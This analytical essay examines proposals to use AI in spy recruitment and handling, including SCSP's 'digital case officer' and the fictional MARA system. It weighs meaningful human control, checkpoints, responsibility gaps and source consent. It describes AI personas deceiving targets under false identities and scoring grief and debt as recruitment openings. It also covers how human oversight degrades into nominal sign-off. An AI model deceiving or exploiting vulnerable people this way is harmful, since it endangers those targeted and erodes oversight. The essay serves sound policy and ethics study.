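# Human control over AI in espionage: who decides on recruitment, tasking and high-risk acts

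## How spies are recruited and run, and where AI enters

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is information that an intelligence service collects from people rather than from satellites, telephone intercepts or computer networks. Some of it comes from open conversation, but this section is about secret sources, who have access to something a foreign government wants to know and pass it on at great risk to themselves. The intelligence officer who recruits and runs such a source is called a case officer, and the source is called an asset. Officers also call assets "agents", which is confusing now that the word also refers to AI software that plans and carries out several steps with limited supervision.

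Governments recruit spies because they cannot sit in on each other's meetings. *ai and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service, which sends case officers to find people with access to foreign decision-making. Former officials and researchers now propose a further delegation, from the case officer to AI. This raises the question, so far settled by rank, of who decides whom to recruit, what to ask of that person, and which risks are worth taking.

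### From stranger to asset

Officers call the process of recruiting and running spies the recruitment cycle. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who served as a CIA case officer in Latin America, lists five steps: spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle. Popular accounts such as Spyscape's *Agent Handling 101* add a sixth, termination, which here means only the end of the relationship.

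Osman, an invented source, is an accountant in the procurement office of a foreign defence ministry, where he pays the invoices for a missile programme. A case officer posing as a trade official meets him at a reception.

Spotting begins with a requirement, in this case from analysts or policymakers who want to know about the missile programme. Osman's job suggests he may have access to that information. At this stage the decision is largely the case officer's. Mulligan notes that officers recognise obvious subjects such as terrorism without help, while headquarters sends them requests on specialised ones. Nothing has happened to Osman yet, but if the officer has misunderstood his job, every later step will endanger him even though he doesn't have the information they want.

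With guidance from headquarters, the officer then assesses whether Osman sees the contracts or only the totals, whether he is discreet, and what he wants. Osman may also be a dangle, someone the local security service has placed in the officer's path as bait.

If the answers are good, Osman becomes a developmental, someone the officer is cultivating but has not recruited. This can take months of lunches and small favours. MacDonald, a blogger whose outline of the cycle draws on a CIA journal article, includes in this step a test of whether the person will respond to a first request for information. The officer still controls the pace. Osman believes he has made a friend in the trade business. This period is dangerous for him because he does not know he has anything to hide, and a security service watching the officer may notice him too.

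At recruitment, the officer asks Osman to work for the service. The service must decide that it wants him, which requires a senior officer's approval, and Osman must decide whether to accept. He may refuse and report the approach, or agree without understanding what he has agreed to. *The Digital Case Officer*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is the fullest public proposal for AI in this work. It says that ethical services may hide some things from potential recruits but generally make sure that assets understand the risks and are willing to bear them.

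Handling is everything after recruitment: meetings, payment, security advice and tasking, which means telling the asset what to find out or do. Asking Osman what he remembers of a contract is much less dangerous than asking him to photograph the ledger. The second is a high-risk act, a step that could seriously harm him, other people or the state that runs him. The case officer proposes such a task and a superior has to permit it. Getting caught is usually worse for the asset than for the officer. Mulligan writes that when a security service catches the two meeting, the best outcome for the officer is expulsion and the best for the asset is prison, and SCSP mentions execution as a possible outcome for the asset.

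The relationship ends when the officer hands Osman to a successor or when the service drops him, perhaps because he has moved to a post with no access. Mulligan lists loss of access and fear of being dropped among the reasons assets start to invent information. Osman is still in danger after the last meeting, because cameras and phone networks leave records that a security service can search years later. SCSP warns that an old digital trace may expose an officer long after the event, and anyone who met that officer is then exposed as well.

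### Motives, tests and a second opinion

The reasons Osman might agree to spy are traditionally summarised as MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. He may have debts or despise the regime, the officer may know something that would ruin him, or his superiors may have repeatedly passed him over. Mulligan gives the C as "compromise", which refers to the damaging secret rather than the pressure it allows. According to SCSP, an ethical case officer works through mutual interest and incentives and avoids undue coercion, so the list describes what can motivate people but doesn't justify using every method it suggests.

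Some in the profession think the list is crude. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Burkett argued that recruiters must learn what researchers had discovered since the early 1980s about human motives and how to influence them. His alternative, RASCLS, stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof. On this view, an officer who has quietly helped with Osman's school fees has learned that Osman needs money and has also made him feel obliged to give something in return.

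A source's motives can also depend on the field they work in. Mulligan expects that some potential sources inside foreign AI programmes would respond to the familiar appeal to help the West win, while others would find geopolitics trivial compared with the danger of AI and would want to hear that the United States would develop it carefully.

Osman may be lying, however he comes to agree to spy. Asset validation means testing whether an asset is genuine, has the access he claims and is free of an adversary's control. The difficulty is clearest with walk-ins, people who turn up and offer their services. Many of the most valuable assets in history began this way, according to Mulligan, but most walk-ins are disturbed, dishonest or bait, and a station usually cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. AI has already made validation harder in principle. A dishonest asset could train a small model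 on his past reports, his colleagues' names and the way his case officer questions him, then have it produce plausible secrets before each meeting. Mulligan says that assets "may already be" doing something like this, but that is only a suspicion.

These uncertainties help explain why a junior officer cannot approve a recruitment he proposes. Under the existing rule, as SCSP describes it, junior officers must get the agreement of more senior ones before they launch an operation. The senior officer with that authority, called the approving officer, weighs the possible gain against the risks, the costs and the agency's ethical standards. A case officer who has spent eight months on Osman has good reason to want him to be a genuine source. His superior has not worked with Osman and may know of other operations in the same ministry. That knowledge matters because, as Mulligan points out, the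 diplomatic consequences of one exposed meeting damage other operations too.

### The same cycle with AI in it

SCSP uses the term "digital case officer" for an AI system that would do parts of this job. Its proposal came out of workshops that began in early 2025 with former HUMINT practitioners, lawyers, people from the AI industry and serving intelligence experts. The proposal draws only on unclassified material and looks one to three years ahead.

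Under this scheme, software finds Osman without anyone having to meet him at a reception. It searches social media, professional forums, commercial data and leaked databases for people with useful access, then scores and ranks them by suitability, access and motivation. Before SCSP's paper, a 2024 Aspen Institute essay by the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank suggested using AI to identify potential sources and reconstruct the daily patterns of people a service hopes to recruit. The system would then search the same data, including Osman's posts and finances, for debts, grievances and beliefs, and sort them under the MICE headings.

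The proposal departs furthest from current practice in the development stage. The AI itself would talk to Osman, using a false identity with a matching back story and online history. It could keep up friendly small talk for months and recall every detail he had mentioned. SCSP describes dozens or even hundreds of such conversations at once, with a single case officer overseeing dozens of them. For the pitch, the system could find whistleblowers' accounts or policy papers that matched Osman's particular grievance. It could do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it writes.

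After recruitment, the software would give the spy security advice suited to his situation, warn the human officer if the spy showed signs of strain, adjust his payments to his output, and check his reporting against what headquarters knows to refine the next questions. SCSP's outline of the cycle stops there, without giving AI a role in ending the relationship.

Mulligan is more cautious about letting AI talk to assets. In his article, it mostly talks to the case officer. Before a meeting, the officer would give a secure language model the asset's social media, the operational cables and the political context, and receive advice on wording, topics to avoid, likely objections and clothes. During the meeting, the officer could receive prompts through an earpiece. To validate assets, Mulligan suggests using small drones to check whether they work where they claim to and meet the people they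 say they meet. He makes one large exception for walk-ins, proposing that an "AI officer" handle first contact so that no human officer has to be exposed to them.

With Mulligan's adviser, a person still chooses every sentence said to Osman and can see his face while saying it, but with SCSP's digital case officer, a person might join only after the friendship has formed.

SCSP illustrates the handover with a short story that it says a language model wrote. In 2028 a system called MARA flags a researcher in a foreign ministry, codenamed ALMOND, who has posted anonymous doubts about the ethics of his country's research and seems frustrated and withdrawn. The case officer authorises contact, and MARA chats with him for a week on a technical message board under an anonymous persona. The officer takes over only after he agrees to keep talking and volunteers a secure way to reach him. She later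 meets him, posing as a corporate recruiter, while MARA sends prompts to a device she wears.

The story is meant to show a human in charge, and formally it does. The officer authorises the first contact, corrects the report of the meeting and holds off on approaching one of ALMOND's colleagues. But MARA chose the man the officer considered that morning, and the officer accepts each of MARA's main suggestions. More important, by the time she speaks to ALMOND, before any formal decision to recruit him, he has already offered a private channel to a stranger, which in some countries could be enough to ruin him. SCSP would reserve the recruitment decision for a person, along with the choice of target, dangerous tasking and other steps of grave risk, but a developmental can face serious risk before anyone approves the recruitment.

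The public record shows little about how much of this services already do. Mulligan states that frontier AI is "already changing" how case officers work, but he describes his article as an argument about what they ought to do that makes few claims about current operations. SCSP urges the agencies to launch pilot projects and begin building digital case officers, which suggests it knew of no such system in service, though a paper based on open sources would not reveal a secret one.

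### What the CIA has said in public

The CIA's own statements are more definite, but they mostly concern analysis rather than recruiting and running spies. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had worked on more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced AI "coworkers" for the platforms analysts use. These would help draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with professional standards and flag trends, while people did the thinking.

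Accounts differ on how much humans were involved in that first report. Government Executive has Ellis saying only that AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico story, calls the report "fully autonomous". None of them explains whether an officer checked it before it went out. In any case, an intelligence report deals with information already collected. The Decoder gives data processing and translation as examples of the 300 projects, and neither involves building a relationship with a source.

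Later statements come a little closer to source work. *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026) is the CIA's text of a speech its director prepared for 30 June. In it, he said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with handling human sources. He promised "smart risks" with the technology and said that "only people can decide which path to follow". This commitment is very general and leaves open which people would decide, and at which step. Insurance Journal (2026) added in its report of the speech that guidelines on AI tools had not directly stated how much human involvement their use would require.

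The most recent statement is from 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, Ellis said the agency is already giving officers advanced AI models. In that account, he did not say what tasks officers use them for. He also said the CIA was taking on its largest class in 20 years for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human sources, so the agency evidently does not plan to do without case officers.

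The agency does plan, according to Ellis's forecast in April, for officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. If some of those officers are case officers, their teams will deal with people like Osman. A person or an AI agent will decide to put his name on a list, befriend him under a false identity, ask him to betray his ministry, send him back for the ledger and one day let him go. Which of these decisions must remain with a person?

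## What meaningful human control requires of an intelligence officer

SCSP would keep the gravest of these decisions with a person, under the principle of meaningful human control. The principle requires someone who understands what an AI system is doing, can change the outcome and is accountable for it. SCSP took it from the debate about autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners have argued over its meaning for more than a decade. The principle is hard to apply to espionage mainly because a recruitment can take months, whereas an attack happens at an identifiable moment.

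### The argument over weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. It compared two British government statements. In March 2013 a minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written that letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be lawful.

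Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners must know the target area, why this target was suggested, and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack with a positive act. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Article 36 did not think it was enough for a person to set a mission's parameters, since someone would do that for any weapon people had imagined. Control would also lapse if one weapon went on to make several attacks that each needed separate thought.

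In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding why, has no substantive control. From these they derived four elements of meaningful human control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability to some standard. They admitted that the word "meaningful" mainly marked a concept that still needed a shared definition, and that where to draw the line would ultimately be a political decision.

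The phrase caught on anyway. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations in Geneva stressed the importance of human control, including many that did not endorse it as a formal requirement. Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". One reason, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was that speakers rarely said whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack.

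The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and avoids the word "control". DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, notes in *The End of the Loop* that Washington has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control, and that a 2018 US working paper still treated control as "manual control". DiNapoli thinks this reading is too narrow and argues that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control, though in a disjointed way.

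Whether a rule requires human judgment or human control would matter in espionage. Suppose a senior officer approves the criteria that software uses to look for possible sources, and the software then writes to forty people who fit them. The officer has exercised judgment, and a lawyer could argue that the level of judgment was appropriate. It would be much harder to argue that anyone controlled the approach to the fortieth person.

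The familiar phrase "a human in the loop" is weaker than either. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, used it in 2025 when she said the agency understands when it needs one. DiNapoli objects that the phrase only means a person is present, even if that person isn't paying attention. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop, watching, for keeping a distance from the car in front. Similarly, a case officer who signs off on a recruitment is in the loop for the recruitment, but may not be in the loop for the conversation that led to it.

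Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at Britain's defence science laboratory, use the term "nominal human control" in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* to describe including people mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, when they have too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens. The best-documented cases are in air defence. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who had little to do until they had to decide within seconds, relying on a system they could not easily follow. Bode lists these conditions among the factors in the shooting down of three airliners and in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

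Case officers seldom have to decide in seconds, so the concern about speed applies least to them. The problem of idly supervising a system that is hard to follow applies rather well, as does Bode's wider point that what states habitually do with a weapon gradually defines how much human control people regard as enough. If services get used to an officer signing off only after AI has spent a long time cultivating a potential source, that signature may come to count as meaningful human control.

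### Tracking and tracing

SCSP relies on an account of control with two conditions, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven named tracking and tracing in 2018. Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it. Tracing requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

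If Osman, the invented accountant, tells an AI persona that his son is in hospital and he can't pay the bill, a decent case officer might take this as a reason to slow down, or at least to ask a superior whether offering money now would be an abuse. A system that scores financial distress as an opening would press ahead. Both respond to the news, but tracking requires a response that the officer would think right. A tester could check for this by inventing a hundred people like Osman, giving half of them a sick child, and seeing whether the system slows down or pushes harder with that half.

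Tracking does not require anyone to give an order at the time. A well-designed system could hold back from Osman while its officer slept. A system that needed a person's approval before every message could still fail if that person never saw the line about the hospital.

Formally accepting responsibility for a system meets only part of the tracing requirement. A programme manager who has done so but doesn't know that the system looks for debts does not understand what it can do. If the system then exploits Osman's debts, an inquiry will find someone to punish but no one who was in control. The next section discusses this possible responsibility gap.

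As SCSP words the definition, the reasons that count are those of the people who design and deploy the system. Osman's interest in staying alive counts only as far as the service cares about it. SCSP's ethical principles include a duty to protect sources, but a designer would have to build that duty into the system deliberately.

### What SCSP proposes

SCSP's paper of September 2025 turns the principle into a set of rules for the agencies to adopt. At a minimum, a human must be responsible for four kinds of decision:

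- the final selection of a person to target;
- the formal decision to recruit that person;
- the tasking of an asset to do something high-risk;
- any operational action that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk.

Checkpoints enforce human control. The AI may engage potential sources on its own, but it must stop before recruiting a target and before any tasking that could endanger the source or raise legal problems. SCSP describes the recruitment checkpoint in two ways. In one passage, a designated case officer reviews the case and signs. In another, a senior officer must agree and a second official must also sign. The stricter version is much safer, because the looser one might let the officer who has guided the operation approve the recruitment.

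That second official is a "Digital CI Officer" (CI is counterintelligence). SCSP assumes that hostile services will use their own AI to spot American approaches and set traps, so it wants someone besides the supervising officer to check each operation for signs that the other side controls it.

The operational plan would also name a Responsible Officer for every operation. This would be the chief of station at a CIA office abroad and the special agent in charge at an FBI field office. If something went wrong, that person would answer to internal review or to Congress. SCSP compares this to a case officer's responsibility for an asset's actions.

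The system would log every message, recommendation and action, so that an inspector who asks why it targeted someone gets an answer based on specific data. SCSP suggests that the AI attach a short rationale, hidden from the target, to each message. It might note, for instance, that the target had hesitated about money, so the AI reassured him about payment. This would make a log much quicker to read. But the model generates the rationale too, and it may not describe what actually produced the message. SCSP concedes that full explainability may remain unattainable and calls this approach partial transparency.

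For tasking, policy could set a risk threshold above which a human controller must approve the task. SCSP's examples of such tasks are asking a source to undertake physical activity or to get access to classified information. Other safeguards would include senior approval before any deployment and a ban on recruiting Americans or allied officials without higher authority. Friendly testers would also attack the system, perhaps every six months, and an officer could take over a conversation from a console with one click.

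The scheme is serious and more specific than anything the CIA has said in public, but two of its rules are hard to apply as written.

The rule that a person must choose whom to target leaves it unclear whom the AI may engage on its own. On a strict reading, an officer picks a name and the software then starts to talk, as happens with ALMOND, the researcher in SCSP's short story. But SCSP also imagines AI personas that "cast a wide net" in forums and professional networks for disaffected people willing to talk. In that case, the software would approach many strangers and the officer would choose among those who responded. A person would still make the "final selection," but only after a foreign intelligence service had contacted many people, any of whom might have to explain those messages to their own security service.

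The other is the threshold. A rule that covers every request for classified information will cover almost everything an asset is asked to do, so it would send routine and reckless tasks to the same desk. It might also miss a request for an unclassified staff list, although a ministry that caught Osman copying the list would probably not care that it was unclassified. "Significant risk", in the fourth reserved decision, is undefined. A workable threshold would probably start from the worst thing that could plausibly happen to the person in that country if someone noticed. Where spying is punishable by death, the threshold would be very low and would apply to conversations as well as tasks.

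### Five conditions that can fail

An inspector checking whether an officer has control or merely signs off needs conditions that an operation can be seen to fail. Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of control from NATO research: freedom to choose among the available actions, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. These dimensions and the demands of Article 36 and of Roff and Moyes can be reduced to five conditions for an approving officer.

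| Condition | What the officer needs | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The original messages, the grounds for choosing this person, and the evidence against | Ask the officer to make the best case that the source is bait |
| Time | Enough to read the file and ask questions before the next step | Compare the length of the file with the minutes spent on it |
| Competence | A working knowledge of what the system does well and badly | Ask the officer to predict its reply to a new message, then run it |
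| Power to refuse | A "no" that stops the operation and does not damage a career | Count the refusals and check what the system did after each |
| Answerability | A person who knew beforehand what they would answer for | Ask that person, before the operation starts, to describe it |

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An officer who has every fact but cannot refuse has no control over the operation, and an officer who can refuse but lacks the facts has no basis for deciding. SCSP's sample statistics for overseers would give the number of operations, recruitments and compliance problems. A count of refusals would be at least as useful, because if an officer has never refused a proposal, either the proposals have all been excellent or the officer is not really reviewing them.

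Competence does not require expertise in machine learning. DiNapoli points out that a soldier can use a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, and that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. His test is only that a person can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. But he adds that an army would not hand out mortars whose designers did not understand how they worked. If nobody at the service knows why its software rates one person above another, training the officer who signs off will not solve the problem.

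### ALMOND, step by step

SCSP's story about ALMOND, though fiction, lets us try these conditions on a complete sequence.

The profile that MARA shows the case officer includes ALMOND's anonymous posts, signs of social withdrawal, a high score, and travel data that seem to place him near known liaison locations. Nothing forces her to act that day, and she can refuse. But she has less information than the profile suggests. Someone had to infer that the anonymous posts were his. As far as the story goes, she has no record of how often people with such scores turned out to be willing, or ill, or bait. She also sees only the man MARA picked, not those it passed over. The social withdrawal is also a test of tracking, because MARA treats it as a sign of openness, while a humane officer might treat it as a reason to leave him alone.

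Control is weakest during the week of messages after the officer authorises contact. She has approved an approach and a persona, but MARA adjusts its tone to ALMOND's replies. The exchanges are open to audit, but in the story she receives the full history only at the handover. MARA hands a conversation to a human once it reaches a threshold of interest or trust, so she joins when the approach has already worked. A threshold based on danger would have brought her in earlier, perhaps when ALMOND first wrote something that could identify him.

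She regains control once she takes over. She has the whole conversation, can judge his tone and intentions, and may decide against a meeting. When she meets him, she gains evidence that did not come through MARA, which is her best check on it. She comes closest to a refusal over ALMOND's colleague, whom she lets MARA profile but not contact.

Later, ALMOND's device briefly connects to a network node with a history of cyber-espionage. MARA recommends a delay and she agrees. That evening it reports that his online presence resembles manipulation by a hostile AI, and she authorises a "non-invasive disinformation measure" to hide the operation's purpose. Under SCSP's own rules, the counterintelligence officer should surely be involved at this point, since ALMOND may be a trap, and possibly a senior officer too, since disinformation can carry legal or diplomatic risk. Neither appears in the story.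 MARA both recommended ALMOND and raised the doubts about him, and one officer weighs the recommendation against the doubts alone.

Under SCSP's scheme, the person answerable for the operation would be the officer's chief of station, who does not appear in the story, even though the officer authorised everything. If ALMOND went to prison, an inquiry could trace the operation to the chief's name in the plan, but the chief might not have understood what MARA was doing that week.

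### Where the decision happens in a gradual recruitment

The story ends before anyone asks to recruit ALMOND. Suppose that three months later a senior officer received a request to do so, with a long log, a favourable profile and a list of secrets ALMOND could supply. The senior officer could refuse, but by then ALMOND would have opened a private channel to a stranger and met a foreign officer under a false name. A refusal would undo neither, and would leave ALMOND still in danger and the service with nothing. Each step would have made it harder to refuse and added to the case for approval, much of it in documents that MARA had drafted.

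The problem grows if the AI keeps up its small talk for months, as SCSP envisages. Commitment, one of Burkett's levers of influence, works because someone who has agreed to a small thing finds it harder to refuse a slightly larger one. If a persona uses commitment in this way for half a year, the target may make up his mind before the formal pitch, and the checkpoint would then come too late to influence his decision.

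A defender of SCSP could fairly point out that the officer who spent eight months on Osman also made hundreds of small choices that no superior approved, and that the superior saw the case late, through the account of someone who wanted it to succeed. A complete log of an AI-run case would be a better record than that officer's memory. But a person decided to go to each lunch with Osman, watched him across the table and can say why they ordered another bottle. When an AI runs the case, no person makes the small choices, so human control depends more on the late approval. An AI can also hold dozens of such conversations in a day, which no officer could do.

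The remedy may be to tie checkpoints to changes in the source's exposure as well as to the service's paperwork. Several of these changes are easy to spot in a log: the first message under a false identity, the move from a public forum to a private channel, the first request for something that is not public, the first gift, the first meeting. Software could stop at each without judging whether a risk was "significant". But a source can cross such a line himself, as ALMOND does when he volunteers a secure means of contact, and a checkpoint can then only hold back the reply.

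### Approving an act, approving a plan, or watching with a power to stop

Approving each act individually is closest to what Article 36 wanted for attacks. It suits recruitment, dangerous tasking and the other events on SCSP's reserved list, which are rare and grave enough to justify an hour of someone's attention. Conversations produce too many messages for this approach. An officer with forty AI-run contacts who each receive ten messages a day would have 400 messages to approve, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute each. Well before the end of her shift, she would be approving messages by reflex while still being recorded as the approver of each one.

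A service could approve a bounded plan instead. Boardman and McNeish call this prior control and consider it the only feasible kind when the systems outnumber the people available to watch them. The plan limits time, place and behaviour, and sets conditions for breaking off. For ALMOND, a plan might allow one persona on one message board for ten days, forbid any romantic suggestion or request for non-public information, tell MARA to steer away from private channels, and end the contact if he seemed distressed. This gives the officer something definite to refuse, but the plan is only as good as her foresight. Article 36's old objection also applies, since somebody always sets some parameters, even in a plan as loose as "Engage researchers who seem unhappy". The limits have to be narrow enough that, before the contact begins, she could describe roughly what will happen to this man.

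Under the third arrangement, the AI talks while an officer watches and can stop it. DiNapoli accepts this as real control for a swarm of drones, where the supervisor can't direct each machine but can correct the swarm when some stray. He compares it to stopping a microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. Messages move more slowly than drones, which gives the officer more time to step in, but one message can do permanent harm. Stopping MARA does not erase what ALMOND has already written on somebody else's server. Supervision also depends on attention. An officer who looks in on forty conversations that are nearly always harmless is in much the same position as Bode's air-defence crews, although she has more time and less to keep her alert.

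DiNapoli treats control by designers, operators and supervisors as interdependent, so that less of one requires more of another. In source work, this favours combining a narrow plan for each person, a stop and a fresh human decision whenever that person's exposure is about to rise, and few enough conversations per officer that someone reads them as they happen. This would give up some of the scale that makes the digital case officer attractive to SCSP. When ALMOND offered a secure channel, MARA would have left the message unanswered until an officer who had followed the exchange decided whether his secrets were worth the danger to him.

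## Moral arguments for and against a human decision-maker

Leaving ALMOND's message unanswered until an officer decides causes delay and may lose a source, so requiring a person's decision needs a justification. Philosophers have written little about this question. Petkus, in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, observes that debates about the ethics of espionage have seldom dealt with recruiting and managing agents. The best-known arguments about machines and responsibility come from work on robots and weapons.

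Suppose that Osman, the accountant, has just lost his wife. Software that tracks his posts and bank payments reports that he is more likely to accept a pitch this week than at any time since monitoring began. He is lonely, in debt, and angry that his ministry would not pay for her treatment abroad. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, quote a 2020 proposal to use behavioural analysis for "identifying potential intelligence sources who may be susceptible to persuasion". They also found commentators generally pessimistic about predicting events below the level of a whole population, so a forecast about one man in one week could easily be wrong. But assume the forecast is right, since that makes the moral question harder. May the service approach Osman now, and does it matter whether a person or a machine decides?

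### What would make the recruitment right

The 2022 book *Spying through a Glass Darkly*, by the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre, gives the fullest recent account of when a service may recruit someone. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law* (2024), she summarises her view that a service may spy only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, and only where spying is necessary, proportionate and likely to work.

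A good aim is not enough to permit the service to deceive Osman and put him in danger, because he normally has a right not to be treated this way. In a review of Fabre's *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, Jonathan Parry describes the two justifications she allows. The first is that Osman lacks the right in this case, because he bears enough responsibility for a wrongful threat or owes help to its victims. The second is that he keeps the right but a much greater good overrides it.

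If the regime means to fire its missiles at a neighbour's cities, Osman is helping to pay for an atrocity, and Fabre would say he has a duty to reveal what he knows. How much he must risk depends on how responsible he is. He pays invoices and did not choose the missiles or the targets, so he probably has no duty to risk anything close to execution. If the service only wants to help a domestic arms firm win contracts, it is not morally permitted to recruit him.

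Official approval does not by itself settle whether an act of spying is right. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist who worked for Siemens, gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, and Fabre thinks he was justified anyway. David Omand, a former British intelligence official to whom she is replying, values proper authority because a record of who authorised an operation lets parliament and the courts hold people to account. But Fabre holds, and believes Omand would agree, that an act of spying can be right without proper authority. Authority also cannot make up for a missing just aim or a disproportionate danger, so two senior officers and a lawyer could all approve the pitch to Osman and still wrong him.

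This objection is sound, so a defender of human approval has to show either that having a person decide makes wrongful recruitments rarer, or that someone is owed a human decision even when it doesn't.

### Responsibility, and the officer who takes the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's acts only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of its acts.

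In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons on similar grounds. He held that soldiers may kill in a just war only if someone can answer for the deaths. With autonomous weapons, he argued, the programmers cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander does not pick the particular target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that armies may not use such weapons. SCSP similarly asks whether the programmer, the case officer overseeing the system or the director who approved its use would be responsible if a regime executed an asset whom an AI had recruited.

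SCSP proposes naming an owner in advance, which is also the best reply to Matthias. People are often responsible for things they could not predict in detail. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite, even if they did not know whom it would bite. Likewise, an officer who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system accepts responsibility for the kinds of harm it may do.

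The reply works better in espionage than Matthias's general argument might suggest, because many of the likely harms are of a foreseeable kind. SCSP warned that an AI might calculate that exploiting a target's personal tragedy was the most efficient way to recruit him. After that warning, a service whose software approached Osman at the funeral could hardly claim that the approach was unforeseeable. A responsibility gap would remain only for conduct that nobody could reasonably have imagined.

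Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow differently in 2016. They argued that the crucial question about such weapons is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that some of them could meet this standard. The standard is hard to meet for a digital case officer, which spares the human case officer the danger of meeting Osman in person but leaves him in as much danger as before.

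Naming an owner also creates a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish studied, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, she found that the human operators took the blame, which protected the technical system, even though they had only limited control over it.

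A chief of station could easily end up in this position. The operational plan names her as the person responsible, the software is running forty conversations at once, and in one of them it makes a recruitment pitch to a man who buried his wife that morning. Investigators know whom to blame before they have asked who had control. The officials who set the number of conversations, and the engineers who told the system to look for weak moments, may never have to appear before them. In this respect, naming a responsible person can be worse than leaving a gap in responsibility, which at least leaves people asking who was responsible.

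The service would wrong the chief as well as Osman. Fabre argues that leaders owe their officials protection from the moral harm of making decisions that turn out to be wrongful. In her example, leaders choose not to gather intelligence, knowing that their drone operators will kill innocent people as a result. A service does something similar to an officer when it makes her sign off on an approach she cannot assess.

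People in some posts fairly accept this kind of responsibility. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, but he had the power to train the watch, change the course or refuse to sail. A chief of station can fairly take responsibility for an AI operation if she has comparable power over it, including the power to cut the forty conversations to five. If headquarters withholds that power, it should bear the responsibility.

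### Whether Osman understands what he is accepting

Another argument for a human decision starts from Osman's dignity. An asset bears the gravest risks of an operation, and a service treats him as more than an instrument only if he understands and accepts them. Judging whether he does takes a kind of moral perception that only people have, so a person must decide.

Fabre (2023), in *Reply to Critics*, supports the point about judgement, though she was writing about human recruiters, not AI. She says it is easy to forbid officers to use sexual blackmail, but much harder to work out whether a potential informer grasps the risks and what the work may do to his family. She concludes that officers will always need room for moral judgement about individual cases, and that the practical wisdom this takes is hard to cultivate.

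The profession already recognises that some people cannot give meaningful consent. According to SCSP's appendix on ethics, American and British services regard it as unacceptable to recruit children or people with severe mental incapacity, and they are supposed to take care with refugees and the very poor, whose desperation may look like willingness. The bereaved are not on the list, but the same reasoning applies to them. Osman could recite every risk correctly and still not be weighing them, because at the moment he doesn't much care whether he lives.

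There is also a practical reason to want willing sources. SCSP, citing a chapter by David Perry on recruiting and handling, reports that former CIA officers regard blackmailed assets as servile and unreliable, likely to invent information or defect at the first chance. Someone who agreed to spy during a personal crisis might prove just as unreliable months later. Perry had argued earlier, in *Repugnant Philosophy* (1995), that the professional conduct of intelligence officers deserved public debate and philosophical attention.

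A sceptic would answer that software could check Osman's understanding more thoroughly than an officer. It could ask him the same questions on three different days and compare his answers, without an officer's interest in hearing "yes". The sceptic would add that human officers do not get informed consent during cultivation either. Osman believed from the first lunch that he was talking to a trade official.

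Both points are fair, and the claim that only people can judge understanding may well prove false. But while a human officer lies about her name and employer, an AI persona also lies about whether there is a person there at all. SCSP calls AI-driven deception different in kind because an AI cannot feel empathy or remorse towards the asset. This is a weak reason, since some officers feel little of either, and an officer who fakes warmth also deceives Osman.

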